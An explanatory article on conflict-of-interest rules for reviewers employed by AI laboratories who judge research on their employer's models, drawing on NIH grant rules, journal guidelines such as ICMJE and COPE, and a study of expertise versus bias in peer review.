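# Conflict of interest rules for reviewers who judge research on their own employers' models

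## How reviewing an employer's model creates a conflict of interest

Journals, conferences and funders ask specialists to judge research before they publish, accept or fund it. A reviewer has a conflict of interest when a tie such as a job, a shareholding or a friendship could sway that judgment. A few companies, usually called AI laboratories, build the most capable artificial intelligence models and employ many of the people who understand them best. When a university team writes a paper about one of these models, or a government wants a second opinion on its safety, the obvious reviewer may work for the company that built it.

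Grant agencies, journals, conferences, the laboratories' own safety boards, outside evaluators and expert panels all face a conflict of interest when a reviewer judges research on their own employer's model. Excluding that reviewer removes a likely source of bias, but may also remove the only reviewer who knows how the system works.

### What counts as a conflict

In *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a National Academies expert committee defined a conflict of interest in medicine as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For a reviewer, the primary interest is an accurate verdict on the work. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favors to friends or colleagues. The committee regarded most of these as legitimate in themselves. It explained that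 rules concentrate on money because money is easier to measure, not because it corrupts people more than ambition does.

Under this definition, a conflict of interest is a situation a person is in, so pointing it out doesn't accuse them of anything. A reviewer may be right that their salary would never affect their verdict and still have a conflict. The committee argued against investigating motives case by case because outsiders can rarely establish them and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. People can also be influenced without knowing it. Asking to be judged on the decision rather than on one's finances doesn't help much either, because the people who depend on a decision often cannot check it. In peer review, for example, an editor consults a specialist because the editor cannot settle the question alone.

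Many policies separate real conflicts from apparent ones. Here, a real conflict is a tie covered by a written rule. An apparent conflict is a tie that no rule covers but that would lead a reasonable person to question the reviewer's impartiality. The committee objected to a similar contrast, between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, because it implies that no conflict exists until somebody gives in to temptation, at which point the offense is really something else, such as scientific misconduct. The committee also feared that a loose notion of appearances would expose blameless people to indiscriminate charges. The first objection doesn't apply if "real" means only "covered by a rule", but the second still does, because reviewers need to know in advance which ties will disqualify them.

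A reviewer's employer can create two kinds of conflict in AI research. An institutional conflict exists when the reviewer works for the same organization as an author or applicant. A subject conflict (not an established term) exists when the reviewer's employer made the system under study, whoever wrote the paper. An employee who reviews colleagues' research on their company's own model has both. If outsiders study that model, the employee has only a subject conflict, and a rule based only on the employers of authors and reviewers does not cover it.

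Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies committee rated by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent checks the decision.

The standard remedies follow from this:

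- Disclosure means that the reviewer reports the tie, so that others can take it into account.
- Recusal means taking no part in the review of one item while remaining a reviewer of others.
- Exclusion keeps the person off the panel, or out of the pool of reviewers, altogether.
- A waiver is official permission for a conflicted expert to take part anyway, usually because the expertise is hard to find elsewhere.
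- A look-back period sets how long a past job, payment or collaboration still counts as a conflict.
- Advice without a vote lets an expert answer the panel's questions and leaves the decision to the other members.

The argument for waivers has a long history in medicine. The committee gave the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery. A medical center might let that scientist help design an early trial because the product may not be safe to use without the inventor's help. The committee added that such arrangements should be exceptional.

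### Six possible reviewers for one paper

Suppose a university team reports that Laboratory A's model fails a safety test because, with the right prompts, it gives dangerous instructions that A trained it to withhold. An editor can choose from six possible reviewers. The table lists their ties, first for this paper and then for a variant in which the authors work for A.

| Possible reviewer | Authors at a university | Authors at Laboratory A |
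|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the model | Subject conflict | Subject and institutional conflict |
| Employee in another division of A | Subject conflict | Subject and institutional conflict |
| Employee of rival Laboratory B | Competitor's interest | Competitor's interest |
| Former A employee who still holds shares | Past job and financial stake in A | The same, and the authors may be old colleagues |
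| Professor funded by A | Financial tie to the model's maker | Financial tie to the authors' employer |
| Professor with no ties and no inside knowledge | None | None |

Of the six, the engineer has the strongest motive to reject the paper and the best information for judging it. A published failure reflects on the engineer's own work, and a reviewer looking for reasons to reject a paper can usually find some. But the engineer may also be the only one who knows whether the university team tested the version that customers use or an older one without its safety filter. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that scientists at technology companies generally work under extensive nondisclosure agreements and need approval to publish. The engineer might therefore know exactly why the test went wrong and be unable to explain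 it in a review.

An employee in another division of company A has the same formal conflict of interest as one who works on the model. The personal stake is smaller, though the employee's pay and career still depend on A. Someone who works on A's advertising software may also know little more about the model than an outsider does. The editor then loses almost nothing by turning this reviewer away, which is a reason to ask what a conflicted reviewer knows about the model before granting a waiver.

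Laboratory B did not make the model, so its employee has no subject conflict. But B gains if a competitor looks unsafe, which gives the employee a reason to accept the paper. If B's own model would fail the same test, the employee may instead have a reason to reject it. A look-back period does not fully address the former employee's conflict, because the old job stops counting after some years, but the shares are a present interest that gains or loses value with A's reputation.

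The professor funded by A is harder to assess than the others because the bias may have arisen before the review began. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company picks scientists from a varied pool whose views and methods already suit it, then leaves them alone. A professor whom A chose this way could review the paper sincerely and still favor A.

The professor with no ties can check the statistics and the logic of the experiment but has to take the team's description of the model largely on trust. This reviewer's mistakes will come from ignorance and could favor either side.

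If A's own staff wrote the paper and reported that the model passes, the engineer would be tempted to overlook faults instead of finding them. A rule can catch this variant more easily. AI conferences automatically block matches between reviewers and authors at the same institution, which would stop the engineer from reviewing this paper but not the one in the original case.

### How much of the expertise sits in companies

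Universities mostly have few people who know the largest models as well as the engineer does, so the editor cannot easily choose a reviewer from a university instead. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, companies alone built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, and universities alone built one. OpenAI accounted for 19 models, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. (The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, and it does not include every model.) Outsiders also cannot easily learn what the builders know from published material. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive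 systems.

Computing power is also shifting to companies. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell from about 60 to about 15 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Ownership somewhat overstates the laboratories' control, because the big owners rent out capacity, possibly to universities and governments. Epoch AI also notes elsewhere that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's supply, but adds that this could change within a few years, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole.

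The figures on people are less lopsided. Stanford HAI reports that American and Canadian universities produced 22 percent more AI PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, and that the whole increase went into academia. Companies still hired most of the graduates in 2024, taking 62.75 percent against academia's 31.59 percent, according to *AI in Academia*, Wally Boston's blog post on the index. The company share had peaked at 77 percent in 2022. One would expect a fall of about that size if companies hired the same number of graduates each year from a growing pool.

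Academia also still produces most AI papers. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1 percent of 2024 AI publications with known author affiliations to academia and 11.5 percent to industry. An editor who needs a reviewer competent in machine learning can therefore find one without company ties to the authors or the model. But few people outside the companies have direct knowledge of how developers trained a particular frontier model, which safeguards surround it, and what they saw in their own tests. The argument for admitting conflicted reviewers is strongest when a verdict depends on such facts, and much weaker for an ordinary methods paper.

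### How common the ties are

Researchers were already raising concerns about company money in AI research by 2020. That year, in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences. They found an explicit conflict of interest statement in three papers, although 15 to 20 percent of the purely academic papers thanked a company in their acknowledgments. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which first circulated in 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. At four elite universities, 52 percent of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies; among those who had published on AI ethics, the share was 58 percent. Abdalla and Abdalla did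 not claim to prove any intent to influence, and they could not trace many faculty members' funding.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) did a larger count in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI concerned with human language, and its main professional association keeps nearly all of the field's papers in one public archive. Bosten and Kleinberg downloaded 66,924 papers and kept the 58,687 that their software could read properly. They then searched the authors' affiliations for company names and corporate abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH", and counted a paper as conflicted if at least one author had an industry affiliation.

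Over the whole period, 27.65 percent of the papers met that test. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024. This is the basis for the summary that about a third of peer-reviewed NLP papers contain a conflict. Only 2.68 percent of the papers came entirely from companies, so most of those with a conflict were collaborations with universities. Prestigious venues had a higher share, with 35 percent at EMNLP and 32 percent at ACL, two of the field's main conferences, against 18 percent at workshops. Bosten and Kleinberg take no position on whether the ties did harm. They propose a mandatory conflict statement for authors, which the association did not require.

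The exact share of papers with an industry affiliation is uncertain. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) relies on an earlier count of the same archive, which found an industry affiliation on 13.3 percent of papers from 2022, well under half of Bosten and Kleinberg's figure for that year. The two counts select papers and label employers differently, but both show company involvement growing.

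A more basic limit is that Bosten and Kleinberg counted authors' ties, not reviewers'. Their test also doesn't depend on what a paper is about. It flags a Google employee's paper on medieval grammar but not a university paper on Google's latest model. A survey by Aitken and colleagues gives some idea of how common that second kind of paper is. Of 100 papers drawn at random from EMNLP 2022, 50 had only academic authors. Of those 50, 43 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on large amounts of text, and companies produce nearly all such models. Using a company's model is not the same as judging it, so at most 43 of the 50 papers could pose a conflict because of their subject, and probably fewer do. A count of authors' employers would miss all of these conflicts.

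The closest evidence on reviewers comes from social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They looked for ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft (funding, joint work or employment) within each journal's look-back period of three to five years. Journals seldom name their reviewers, but 49 of the papers did. About 30 percent of the 82 named reviewers had ties recent enough to call for disclosure, as did 34 percent of the 80 academic editors.

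Those 82 may not be typical, because they had agreed to let the journals name them. Social media research also depends on company data in ways that other fields may not. The count may also be too low. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Some of the reviewers may have told the journals about their ties privately, but none of the ties appeared in the published papers.

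## Grant panels: the NIH rules and the funders of AI safety research

A conflicted reviewer can do more damage on a grant panel than at a journal, because a team whose paper is rejected can send it to another journal, while a team that fails to win a grant may never do the research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US government medical research, has published detailed rules on reviewers' conflicts of interest. The rules come from a US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulation, *Scientific Peer Review of Research Grant Applications* (42 CFR Part 52h), and from guidance that NIH last updated on November 16, 2026. They cover biomedical and behavioral research and don't mention AI, but they show how a large funder treats reviewers who work for an interested party, and which interested parties it leaves out.

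### Who declares a conflict and who decides

NIH reviews most grant applications twice. A panel of scientists, often called a study section, scores their scientific merit. An advisory council that includes lay members then weighs the panel's advice against NIH's priorities. The conflict rules in Part 52h cover only the panel. Federal employees may fill at most a quarter of its seats, and NIH put their share at about 1 percent in the Federal Register (2004). Nearly all reviewers therefore work outside the federal government.

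An NIH employee called the scientific review officer manages each panel. Before the meeting, reviewers check the lists of applications, investigators and institutions for ties that might matter and report them to the officer. The officer decides whether each tie is a conflict and what to do about it. Reviewers who feel unable to be objective must withdraw, however small the tie.

Reviewers also sign two certifications, described in NIH's *Revised Policy for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Initial Peer Review* (2012). Before the meeting, they certify that they have told the officer about every real or apparent conflict they know of. Afterwards, they certify that they took no part in discussing or scoring any application where they had a conflict.

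The interests of a reviewer's spouse, domestic partner, parents, children and recent research colleagues also count, but only if the reviewer knows about them or, for an apparent conflict, the officer does. NIH added that limit after commenters on the draft regulation pointed out that an interest the reviewer doesn't know about can hardly bias the review.

Most of this depends on reviewers' honesty. Officers aren't allowed to tell applicants whether a particular reviewer had to step aside, so an applicant who suspects a conflict can't find out how NIH handled it.

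### Leaving the room and leaving the meeting

A reviewer who is recused, or "out of the room", stays on the panel but may not see, discuss or score the application in question, and leaves while the others talk about it. A reviewer who is "out of the meeting" may not serve on that panel at all. NIH uses both remedies for grants but only the "out of the meeting" rule for contracts, in which the government pays for a specific piece of research or development. The table gives the main examples from the 2026 guidance.

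| Reviewer's tie | Grant review | Contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Has a major role in the project, or would gain money directly from it | Out of the meeting | Out of the meeting |
| Works for the applicant | Out of the room | Out of the meeting |
| Has an indirect financial interest above $10,000, such as fees or shares | Out of the room | Out of the meeting |
| Worked with a key member of the team in the past three years | Out of the room | Out of the meeting |
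| Was a key member's trainee or adviser | Out of the room for ten years | Out of the meeting for three years |
| Is interviewing, or recently interviewed, at a key member's institution | Out of the room | No separate entry |
| Wrote a letter of support, or sits on the project's advisory board | Out of the room | Out of the meeting |

The guidance's entry on job interviews does not say how long a period "recently" covers. The HHS regulation, which also applies to contracts, treats a reviewer who is negotiating for a job with the applicant as if they already had one. This could matter a good deal in AI, because companies hire most of the field's new PhDs.

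NIH now applies a ten-year period to trainees and advisers, but in 2012 it applied only three years to anyone the reviewer had mentored or trained. The $10,000 limit hasn't changed since 2004. NIH first proposed $5,000, then raised it to match another federal regulation. It wanted scientists to be able to accept a speaking fee or a short consultancy without losing the right to review, and it reasoned that an officer could still treat a worrying payment below the limit as an apparent conflict. Shares the reviewer already owns count toward the limit at their current value, so an AI company's employee with even a modest holding would have a conflict if that company were the applicant.

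An employee of the applicant only has to leave the room in grant review but is removed from the panel in contract review. Under the regulation, a reviewer with a real conflict over one contract proposal generally may not review any proposal that answers the same request. The likely reason is that these proposals compete with each other, so a reviewer could help an employer's proposal by marking down the others, and leaving the room for one proposal would not prevent that.

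A grant panel considers many unrelated projects, so marking one down does little to help another. A standing NIH panel reviews 40 to 80 applications at each meeting, according to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an early draft of an economist's study of NIH panels. Competition is more direct when NIH sets money aside for a narrow topic and invites applications for it, and the 2012 policy was stricter in those cases. It barred an investigator with a major role in one application from reviewing any of the others in the same call.

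NIH also requires a different panel to review a grant application from a member of a standing panel, because people who meet regularly may not be objective about one another. Some scientists objected that the rule insulted panel members and put them at a disadvantage. NIH kept it, replying that its data showed no disadvantage.

NIH does not normally count it as a conflict if a reviewer works in the same scientific area as the applicant, belongs to the same research network, or has written a review article with the applicant. It also generally ignores joint authorship of papers with very large author lists. That exception would be sensible for AI, since the report on a new model can list hundreds of authors, many of whom have never worked together.

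### Two divisions of one company

Large universities pose a problem for any rule about employees of the same institution, because two professors there may have no other connection. The regulation therefore allows the NIH director to treat parts of a large organization as separate organizations if they are independent enough and a reviewer in one part has no responsibilities that would significantly affect the other.

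In 2012, NIH gave examples of which parts of an institution counted as separate. The campuses of the University of California did, as did Harvard's affiliates. At Johns Hopkins, the engineering school and the school of arts and sciences counted as separate even though they share a campus, but the biology and chemistry departments within one school did not.

The 2012 exception covered academic institutions, hospitals, health centers, research institutes and federal agencies, but not companies, so it would not help an employee of Laboratory A's advertising division who sits on a panel when A's model developers apply for a grant. The wording of the regulation is broader ("large or multicomponent organization"), so the director could in principle extend the exception to a company.

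Employee shareholdings make the exception hard to justify for divisions of one company. A university has no shareholders, and a grant to its medical school does not enrich a professor of engineering. But employees of Google's advertising business and of Google DeepMind may both hold shares in their parent company, Alphabet, and those shares gain or lose value with the whole group. Even if NIH accepted two divisions as separate employers, an employee with more than $10,000 in company stock would arguably still have a financial conflict. The exception could work for a subsidiary with its own management and no common share plan, but it would probably change nothing for most technology employees.

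### When Laboratory A is not the applicant

In the cases so far, the reviewer's employer has applied for the grant. Suppose instead that a university team applies for a grant to find out why Laboratory A's safety training fails, and one of the laboratory's engineers is on the panel. Does the engineer have a real conflict of interest, an apparent one, or none?

HHS uses some fixed criteria to define a real conflict. A reviewer has one if they are a salaried employee of the applicant or the principal investigator, could gain any money directly from the application, or receive more than $10,000 a year from the applicant or the investigator. The engineer meets none of these criteria, because their salary and shares come from A, which hasn't applied for anything. So a biologist at the applicant's university who has never met the team would have to leave the room, while the engineer could stay,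 even though the team wants to test the engineer's work.

Apart from the fixed tests, a reviewer has a real conflict if the officer decides, or the reviewer admits, that the reviewer has "any other interest" in the application that is likely to bias the evaluation. An apparent conflict exists if a reasonable person would doubt the reviewer's impartiality, even if the officer thinks actual bias is unlikely.

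Under these definitions, the engineer probably has a real conflict, because they have an obvious reason to give a low score to a project designed to expose faults in their own work. The case of an employee in another division of A is harder to judge, but that employee probably has only an apparent conflict. Both must withdraw unless NIH grants a waiver, so the officer can deal with a subject conflict.

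But somebody has to notice the conflict first. NIH directs reviewers to look for ties to the applications, investigators and institutions under review. A list of investigators and institutions would not include Laboratory A, whose name might appear only in the project description. An engineer at Laboratory A who checks that list for their employer could honestly report no conflict. An officer without a background in AI might not realize that the proposal involves A's system.

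The tie is stronger if the university's budget includes computing time or model access from A, because a grant would then send money to the reviewer's employer. NIH's guidance on grants focuses on money that would go to the reviewer or a close relative. For contracts, NIH (2014) went further and barred anyone whose employer or institution could gain directly from a proposal. That would cover A's engineer even though A had submitted no proposal. The 2026 guidance does not list this situation among its examples.

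US law has a test that would fit the engineer better, but it applies to federal employees. As NIH explained in 2012, a federal employee has a conflict in any matter that will directly and predictably affect their own financial interests or those of certain others, including an outside organization they work for. The organization does not need to be a party to the matter. In 2004 NIH confirmed that ordinary panel members were not federal employees, partly so that institutional conflicts under the stricter rules would not automatically disqualify them. NIH had reason to avoid this, since almost every active scientist belongs to an institution with some interest in NIH money. Even the stricter test might miss some cases, because a single study of a model's weaknesses could embarrass A without predictably affecting its finances.

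A commenter on the draft regulation called the distinction between real and apparent conflicts artificial and proposed a single definition based on whether a personal advantage was strong enough to threaten an unbiased review. NIH kept both categories but clarified that a real conflict need not involve money. For A's engineer, the distinction mainly affects how hard it is to get a waiver.

### The waiver clause

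The director may waive a real conflict only if there are "no other practical means for securing appropriate expert advice" on the application and the conflict is not so substantial that it is likely to affect the integrity of the reviewer's advice. The conditions for waiving an apparent conflict are looser. The review must be difficult or impractical without the reviewer, and their participation must not impair the integrity of the process.

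The 2012 policy gave this power to one official, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, who could not delegate it. The review officer or another designated official had to explain the circumstances in writing and get written approval before the meeting. Contracts also have a narrower waiver, which lets an indispensable expert who has a conflict with one proposal review the others but not that one. In 2014 NIH expected to consider waivers for the most serious contract conflicts, including direct gain to the reviewer's employer, only in "extremely rare circumstances".

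People who want laboratory staff to review research on their own models usually argue that nobody else knows enough, which is the first condition. The engineer might meet it. The second condition is much harder to meet, because the engineer's knowledge and stake come from the same job. An NIH waiver suits an expert with rare knowledge and a weak tie to the laboratory, such as someone who left A two years ago, sold their shares and remembers how the safety training worked. The US drug regulator also grants waivers to members of its advisory panels, under its own rules.

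The next table applies the NIH rules to the six reviewers from the earlier example, first for the university's application and then for Laboratory A's. "Officer's judgment" means that no fixed test applies and the officer must decide whether the tie amounts to a real or an apparent conflict.

| Possible reviewer | University applies | Laboratory A applies |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the model | Officer's judgment; probably a real conflict | Out of the room, or out of the meeting with a major role in the project |
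| Employee in another division of A | Officer's judgment; probably an apparent conflict | Out of the room, unless NIH accepts the division as separate and the employee's shares are worth $10,000 or less |
| Employee of rival Laboratory B | Officer's judgment | Officer's judgment |
| Former A employee who still holds shares | Officer's judgment | Out of the room if the shares exceed $10,000 or the reviewer worked with the team in the past three years |
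| Professor funded by A | Officer's judgment | Out of the room if A paid the professor more than $10,000 in the past year |
| Professor with no ties | May review | May review |

Fixed tests settle most of the cases when A applies for the grant. When the university applies, they settle none of the five cases in which the reviewer has some interest in the outcome, so two officers could reasonably reach different decisions about the same person.

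The professor funded by A is hard to classify even in the second column. Consulting fees clearly count toward the limit, but a research grant that A pays to the professor's university may not, because the professor may depend on it without receiving any of it as income. If the money came with joint research, the three-year rule for collaborators would apply. The rival from Laboratory B is also hard to classify. NIH doesn't treat work in the same area as a conflict, which makes sense for academics but makes less sense for companies that sell competing products.

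### What closely related reviewers add

Every recusal removes some expertise from the panel. The economist Danielle Li tried to measure that loss at NIH. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

The 2013 draft explains the reasoning with a simple model. A committee wants to fund a project only if its expected quality is above U, the value the committee could get by spending the money elsewhere. A reviewer from another field has a rough idea of the project's quality and recommends it if the expected quality is above U. A reviewer from the same field can judge its quality more accurately but also gets a private benefit, B, when their field wins money, so they recommend the project whenever its expected quality is above U − B.

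When B is small, the committee still learns something useful from the recommendation. Once B passes a certain level, the reviewer would praise almost anything, so the praise is uninformative and the committee funds nothing because of it. Expertise and bias therefore have different effects. Expertise makes strong applications do better and weak ones do worse in front of related reviewers, while bias makes related applications do better whatever their quality, or worse if the reviewer sees the applicant as a competitor.

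Li linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the committees that had scored them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more often, so a plain comparison of applicants with and without related reviewers would have confused the effect of the relationship with the quality of the applicant.

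To deal with this problem, Li used the panels' mix of permanent and temporary reviewers. A typical panel has 15 to 30 "permanent" reviewers, who serve for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two groups have similar scientific records, but the permanent members have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. Any remaining difference in their chances should then come from the related reviewers' influence, not the applicants' reputations.

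Quality was harder to measure, because most applications fail and so have no funded results to count. But NIH applicants usually have substantial preliminary results, which they often publish whether or not they win the grant. Li used the words in each application's title to find related papers by the applicant from around the time of the review, too early for the grant to have affected them. She then counted the citations those papers later received.

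In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent in relative terms, which would take a 20 percent chance to about 20.6 percent. Raising an application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation had an equally large effect. Related members also brought information. *When the Experts Are Biased* (Kellogg Insight, 2013), an interview with Li about the working paper, reports that a related permanent reviewer made the committee over 50 percent more sensitive to an application's quality.

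Li then estimated in the draft that the quality of the funded research would fall by 2 to 3 percent if committees treated related applicants as if they were unrelated, which would remove both the bias and the extra information. The American Economic Association's summary of the published study, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), gives the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers as around 3 percent. The published abstract concludes cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

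This is good evidence against excluding scientists for being close to a topic, which NIH doesn't do, but much weaker evidence for letting employees judge research on their employer's products. Li measured intellectual closeness. A reviewer who has cited an applicant may want their shared field to prosper, but the reviewer's salary doesn't depend on it. NIH's rules should also have kept the applicant's colleagues and recent collaborators out of the room, so Li probably measured the bias that remained among reviewers who had passed a conflict check. In the model's terms, A's engineer has a much larger private stake, and it may bias the engineer in the opposite direction, toward rejecting a good project because it could embarrass A.

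Li expressed a similar reservation in the Kellogg interview, arguing that NIH should not bar scientists who work closely together from ever reviewing each other, because too much information would be lost. In financial regulation, however, Li thought the bias of industry insiders might outweigh their expertise, though nobody yet knew. Li also noted that researchers who expect a biased panel may put less effort into their work or their applications, an effect the study could not measure. A university team that expects A's engineer to judge its proposal might choose to study something else.

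Reviewers also don't always favor their own field. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, cite an experiment with blinded applications in which reviewers who were intellectually closer to the applicant gave harsher evaluations. They suggest that experts may sample information differently, for example by noticing more weaknesses. If so, a low score from A's engineer might reflect either a flaw that only an insider could see or a wish to protect the model, and the other panelists would have little chance of telling which.

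A loss of about 3 percent is a lot of good research for a funder the size of NIH, but a smaller fund whose main problem is convincing people that laboratories don't control the results might reasonably accept it in exchange for a panel without insiders. The loss might well be larger in AI, where so much of what experts know about frontier models is secret, but Li's data can't show whether it is.

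### Funds that depend on laboratories

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a funding program called the Alignment Project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, has the AI Safety Fund. Both support outside research on AI safety, and such programs may rely on laboratories for money or advice. A laboratory that helps pay for a safety fund may have several products that an applicant might find fault with. The NIH rules were not written for this situation, since NIH has no such products.

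Suppose Laboratory A gives money to such a fund, and one of A's employees reviews a university's proposal to attack A's model. If the fund copied the NIH lists word for word, the employee would pass every fixed test. The simplest fix would be to add the maker of the system under study to the parties whose employees and shareholders have a conflict. The $10,000 limit and the bans on current employees and job candidates would then apply to A as if it had submitted the proposal.

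The fund would have to decide how much a project must use a model before that model counts as the system under study. The survey by Aitken and colleagues found that most academic papers on language processing use a pre-trained model, and that companies make nearly all of these models. If any use of A's model counted, A's staff could review very few proposals. A better rule would count a model only if the project could produce a finding about it that its maker would care about, such as a failed safety test. A model used only to sort documents would not count.

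Safety funds also tend to invite proposals on a narrow subject and pay for the winners from a fixed budget, which makes them more like NIH contracts than ordinary NIH grants. If Laboratory A's employee left the room only for the proposal about A's model, they could still give high scores to competing proposals, including one that would test Laboratory B's model instead. The contract rule would keep the employee off the panel for the whole call. The fund could still send A written questions about technical facts, such as which version of the model outsiders can use, without letting anyone there score proposals.

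If the fund allows waivers, it needs someone independent to grant them. At NIH, a senior official who does not work for any applicant decides. In a fund that laboratories pay for, the equivalent would be someone whom no donor employs or can remove.

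## Journals: disclosure to an editor who decides

When an NIH review officer finds a conflict, the reviewer usually has to leave the room. A journal editor can either exclude the reviewer or read the review and give it less weight. Journal guidelines therefore mainly ask reviewers to declare their ties, and they leave many decisions to the editor.

### What reviewers have to declare

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes guidance that many journals outside the group also follow, though the committee cannot make them do so. Under its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), journals should ask reviewers about their ties when inviting them. Reviewers must tell the editor about any relationships or activities that could bias their opinion of the manuscript, and should withdraw "if the potential for bias exists".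 ICMJE's examples of relevant ties include jobs, consulting work, shares, rivalries and intellectual beliefs.

ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* requires editors to interpret reviewers' comments in light of the ties those reviewers have declared. Editors don't have to follow any reviewer's recommendation, and they are responsible for everything the journal publishes. The instructions on withdrawing and declaring ties don't fit together perfectly, because if every reviewer with a potential bias withdrew, editors would have no declared ties to consider. Presumably ICMJE wants reviewers to withdraw over strong ties and declare weaker ones, but it doesn't say how strong a tie must be before a reviewer should withdraw.

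The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals, is more specific. Under its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017), people should refuse to review if they currently work at the same institution as an author, or if they have recently been an author's mentor, student, close collaborator or grant partner. COPE suggests that "recently" means within the past three years. Reviewers should declare every other possible competing interest and ask the journal if they aren't sure. Anyone who discovers a conflict after accepting should stop reading until the journal replies.

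Nature Portfolio's *Competing interests* policy, which covers *Nature* and its sister journals, is looser and doesn't automatically disqualify a reviewer who has an interest. Reviewers disclose their interests to the editors, who consider them when weighing the recommendation.

A computing example comes from the Association for Information Systems (AIS), whose members study how organizations use information technology. Its council endorsed recommendations in March 2026, after a paper criticized how scholars in the field handled conflicts. AIS (2026) lists possible sources of conflict for editors to judge case by case. They include reviewers who could face "financial, legal, or employment consequences" depending on the evaluation, and reviewers who are unreasonably invested in a result, for instance because it confirms or refutes their own work. An engineer who reviews a paper on their employer's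 model could easily meet both descriptions.

None of these rules mentions employees of AI laboratories, but a general duty to declare conflicts covers those that arise from a manuscript's subject as well as from who wrote it. COPE's bar on reviewing colleagues' work misses subject conflicts. If an engineer at Laboratory A is asked to review a university's paper on A's model, the engineer has to declare the job because it could bias their opinion of the paper, even though nobody at A is an author.

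Reviewers can meet this duty even in double-blind review, which hides the authors' names. The engineer can't check whether a colleague wrote the paper, but can usually see which model it tests.

Disclosure depends on the reviewer's candor, and an engineer who feels objective may see nothing to declare. PLOS, a nonprofit publisher, refers its reviewers to a case in which someone who recommended rejecting a paper had an undisclosed affiliation with a competing institution. Like an NIH review officer, the editor also has to know enough to recognize the conflict. "I work at Laboratory A" is not much use to an editor who doesn't know that the "commercial chatbot" in the paper runs on A's model. AIS found that submission systems mostly lack automatic checks for conflicts.

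A more specific question would be harder to overlook. HRB Open Research, an Irish platform for health research, uses its *Referee Competing Interests* form to ask reviewers whether they have received a salary or other money from an organization with patents relating to the content of the work. It publishes the answers beside the review. A journal could ask the same question about "a model or product tested in the work" and catch most subject conflicts among current employees.

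Reviewers also see results before the public does. If the university's paper contains prompts that defeat A's safety training, the engineer will want to pass them to colleagues so that A can fix the fault. ICMJE requires reviewers to keep manuscripts confidential and forbids them to use unpublished work to further their own interests. An early fix might protect the public, but it could also make the paper look out of date before it is published. The editor could ask the university team to report the fault to A directly, so that the fix doesn't depend on a reviewer breaching confidentiality.

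### How long a past tie counts

Look-back periods vary between journals, and some of the best-known apply only to authors. ICMJE's standard form, which authors fill in, covers financial relationships in the past 36 months, according to John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*. ICMJE sets no period for reviewers.

| Rule | Look-back period | Whose ties |
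|---|---|---|
| ICMJE's standard form | 36 months for financial relationships | Authors |
| ICMJE's recommendations | None stated | Reviewers |
| COPE | Current employment only; about 3 years for mentors, students, close collaborators and grant partners | Reviewers |
| HRB Open Research | 3 years for collaborators and co-authors; none stated for salary | Reviewers |
| AIS | 3 years for a shared institution; 5 years for co-authors | Reviewers and editors |
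| *Nature*, *PNAS*, *Science* | 3, 4 and 5 years | Bak-Coleman and colleagues applied them to authors, editors and reviewers |

The periods in the last row may not apply to reviewers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues took them from the journals' policies on competing interests and applied them to everyone involved in a paper, but a journal may have set its period only for authors' declarations.

The differences matter for people who move between laboratories and universities. A researcher who left Laboratory A four years ago would fall within *Science*'s look-back period but not *Nature*'s. Under COPE's bar on colleagues, the same researcher could have reviewed A's papers the day after leaving, unless they had worked closely with one of the authors. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard for outside evaluators, sets no look-back period. A rule without a fixed period isn't necessarily weaker,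 because ICMJE's general duty covers an old job for as long as it could still bias the reviewer, though two honest people could disagree about how long that is.

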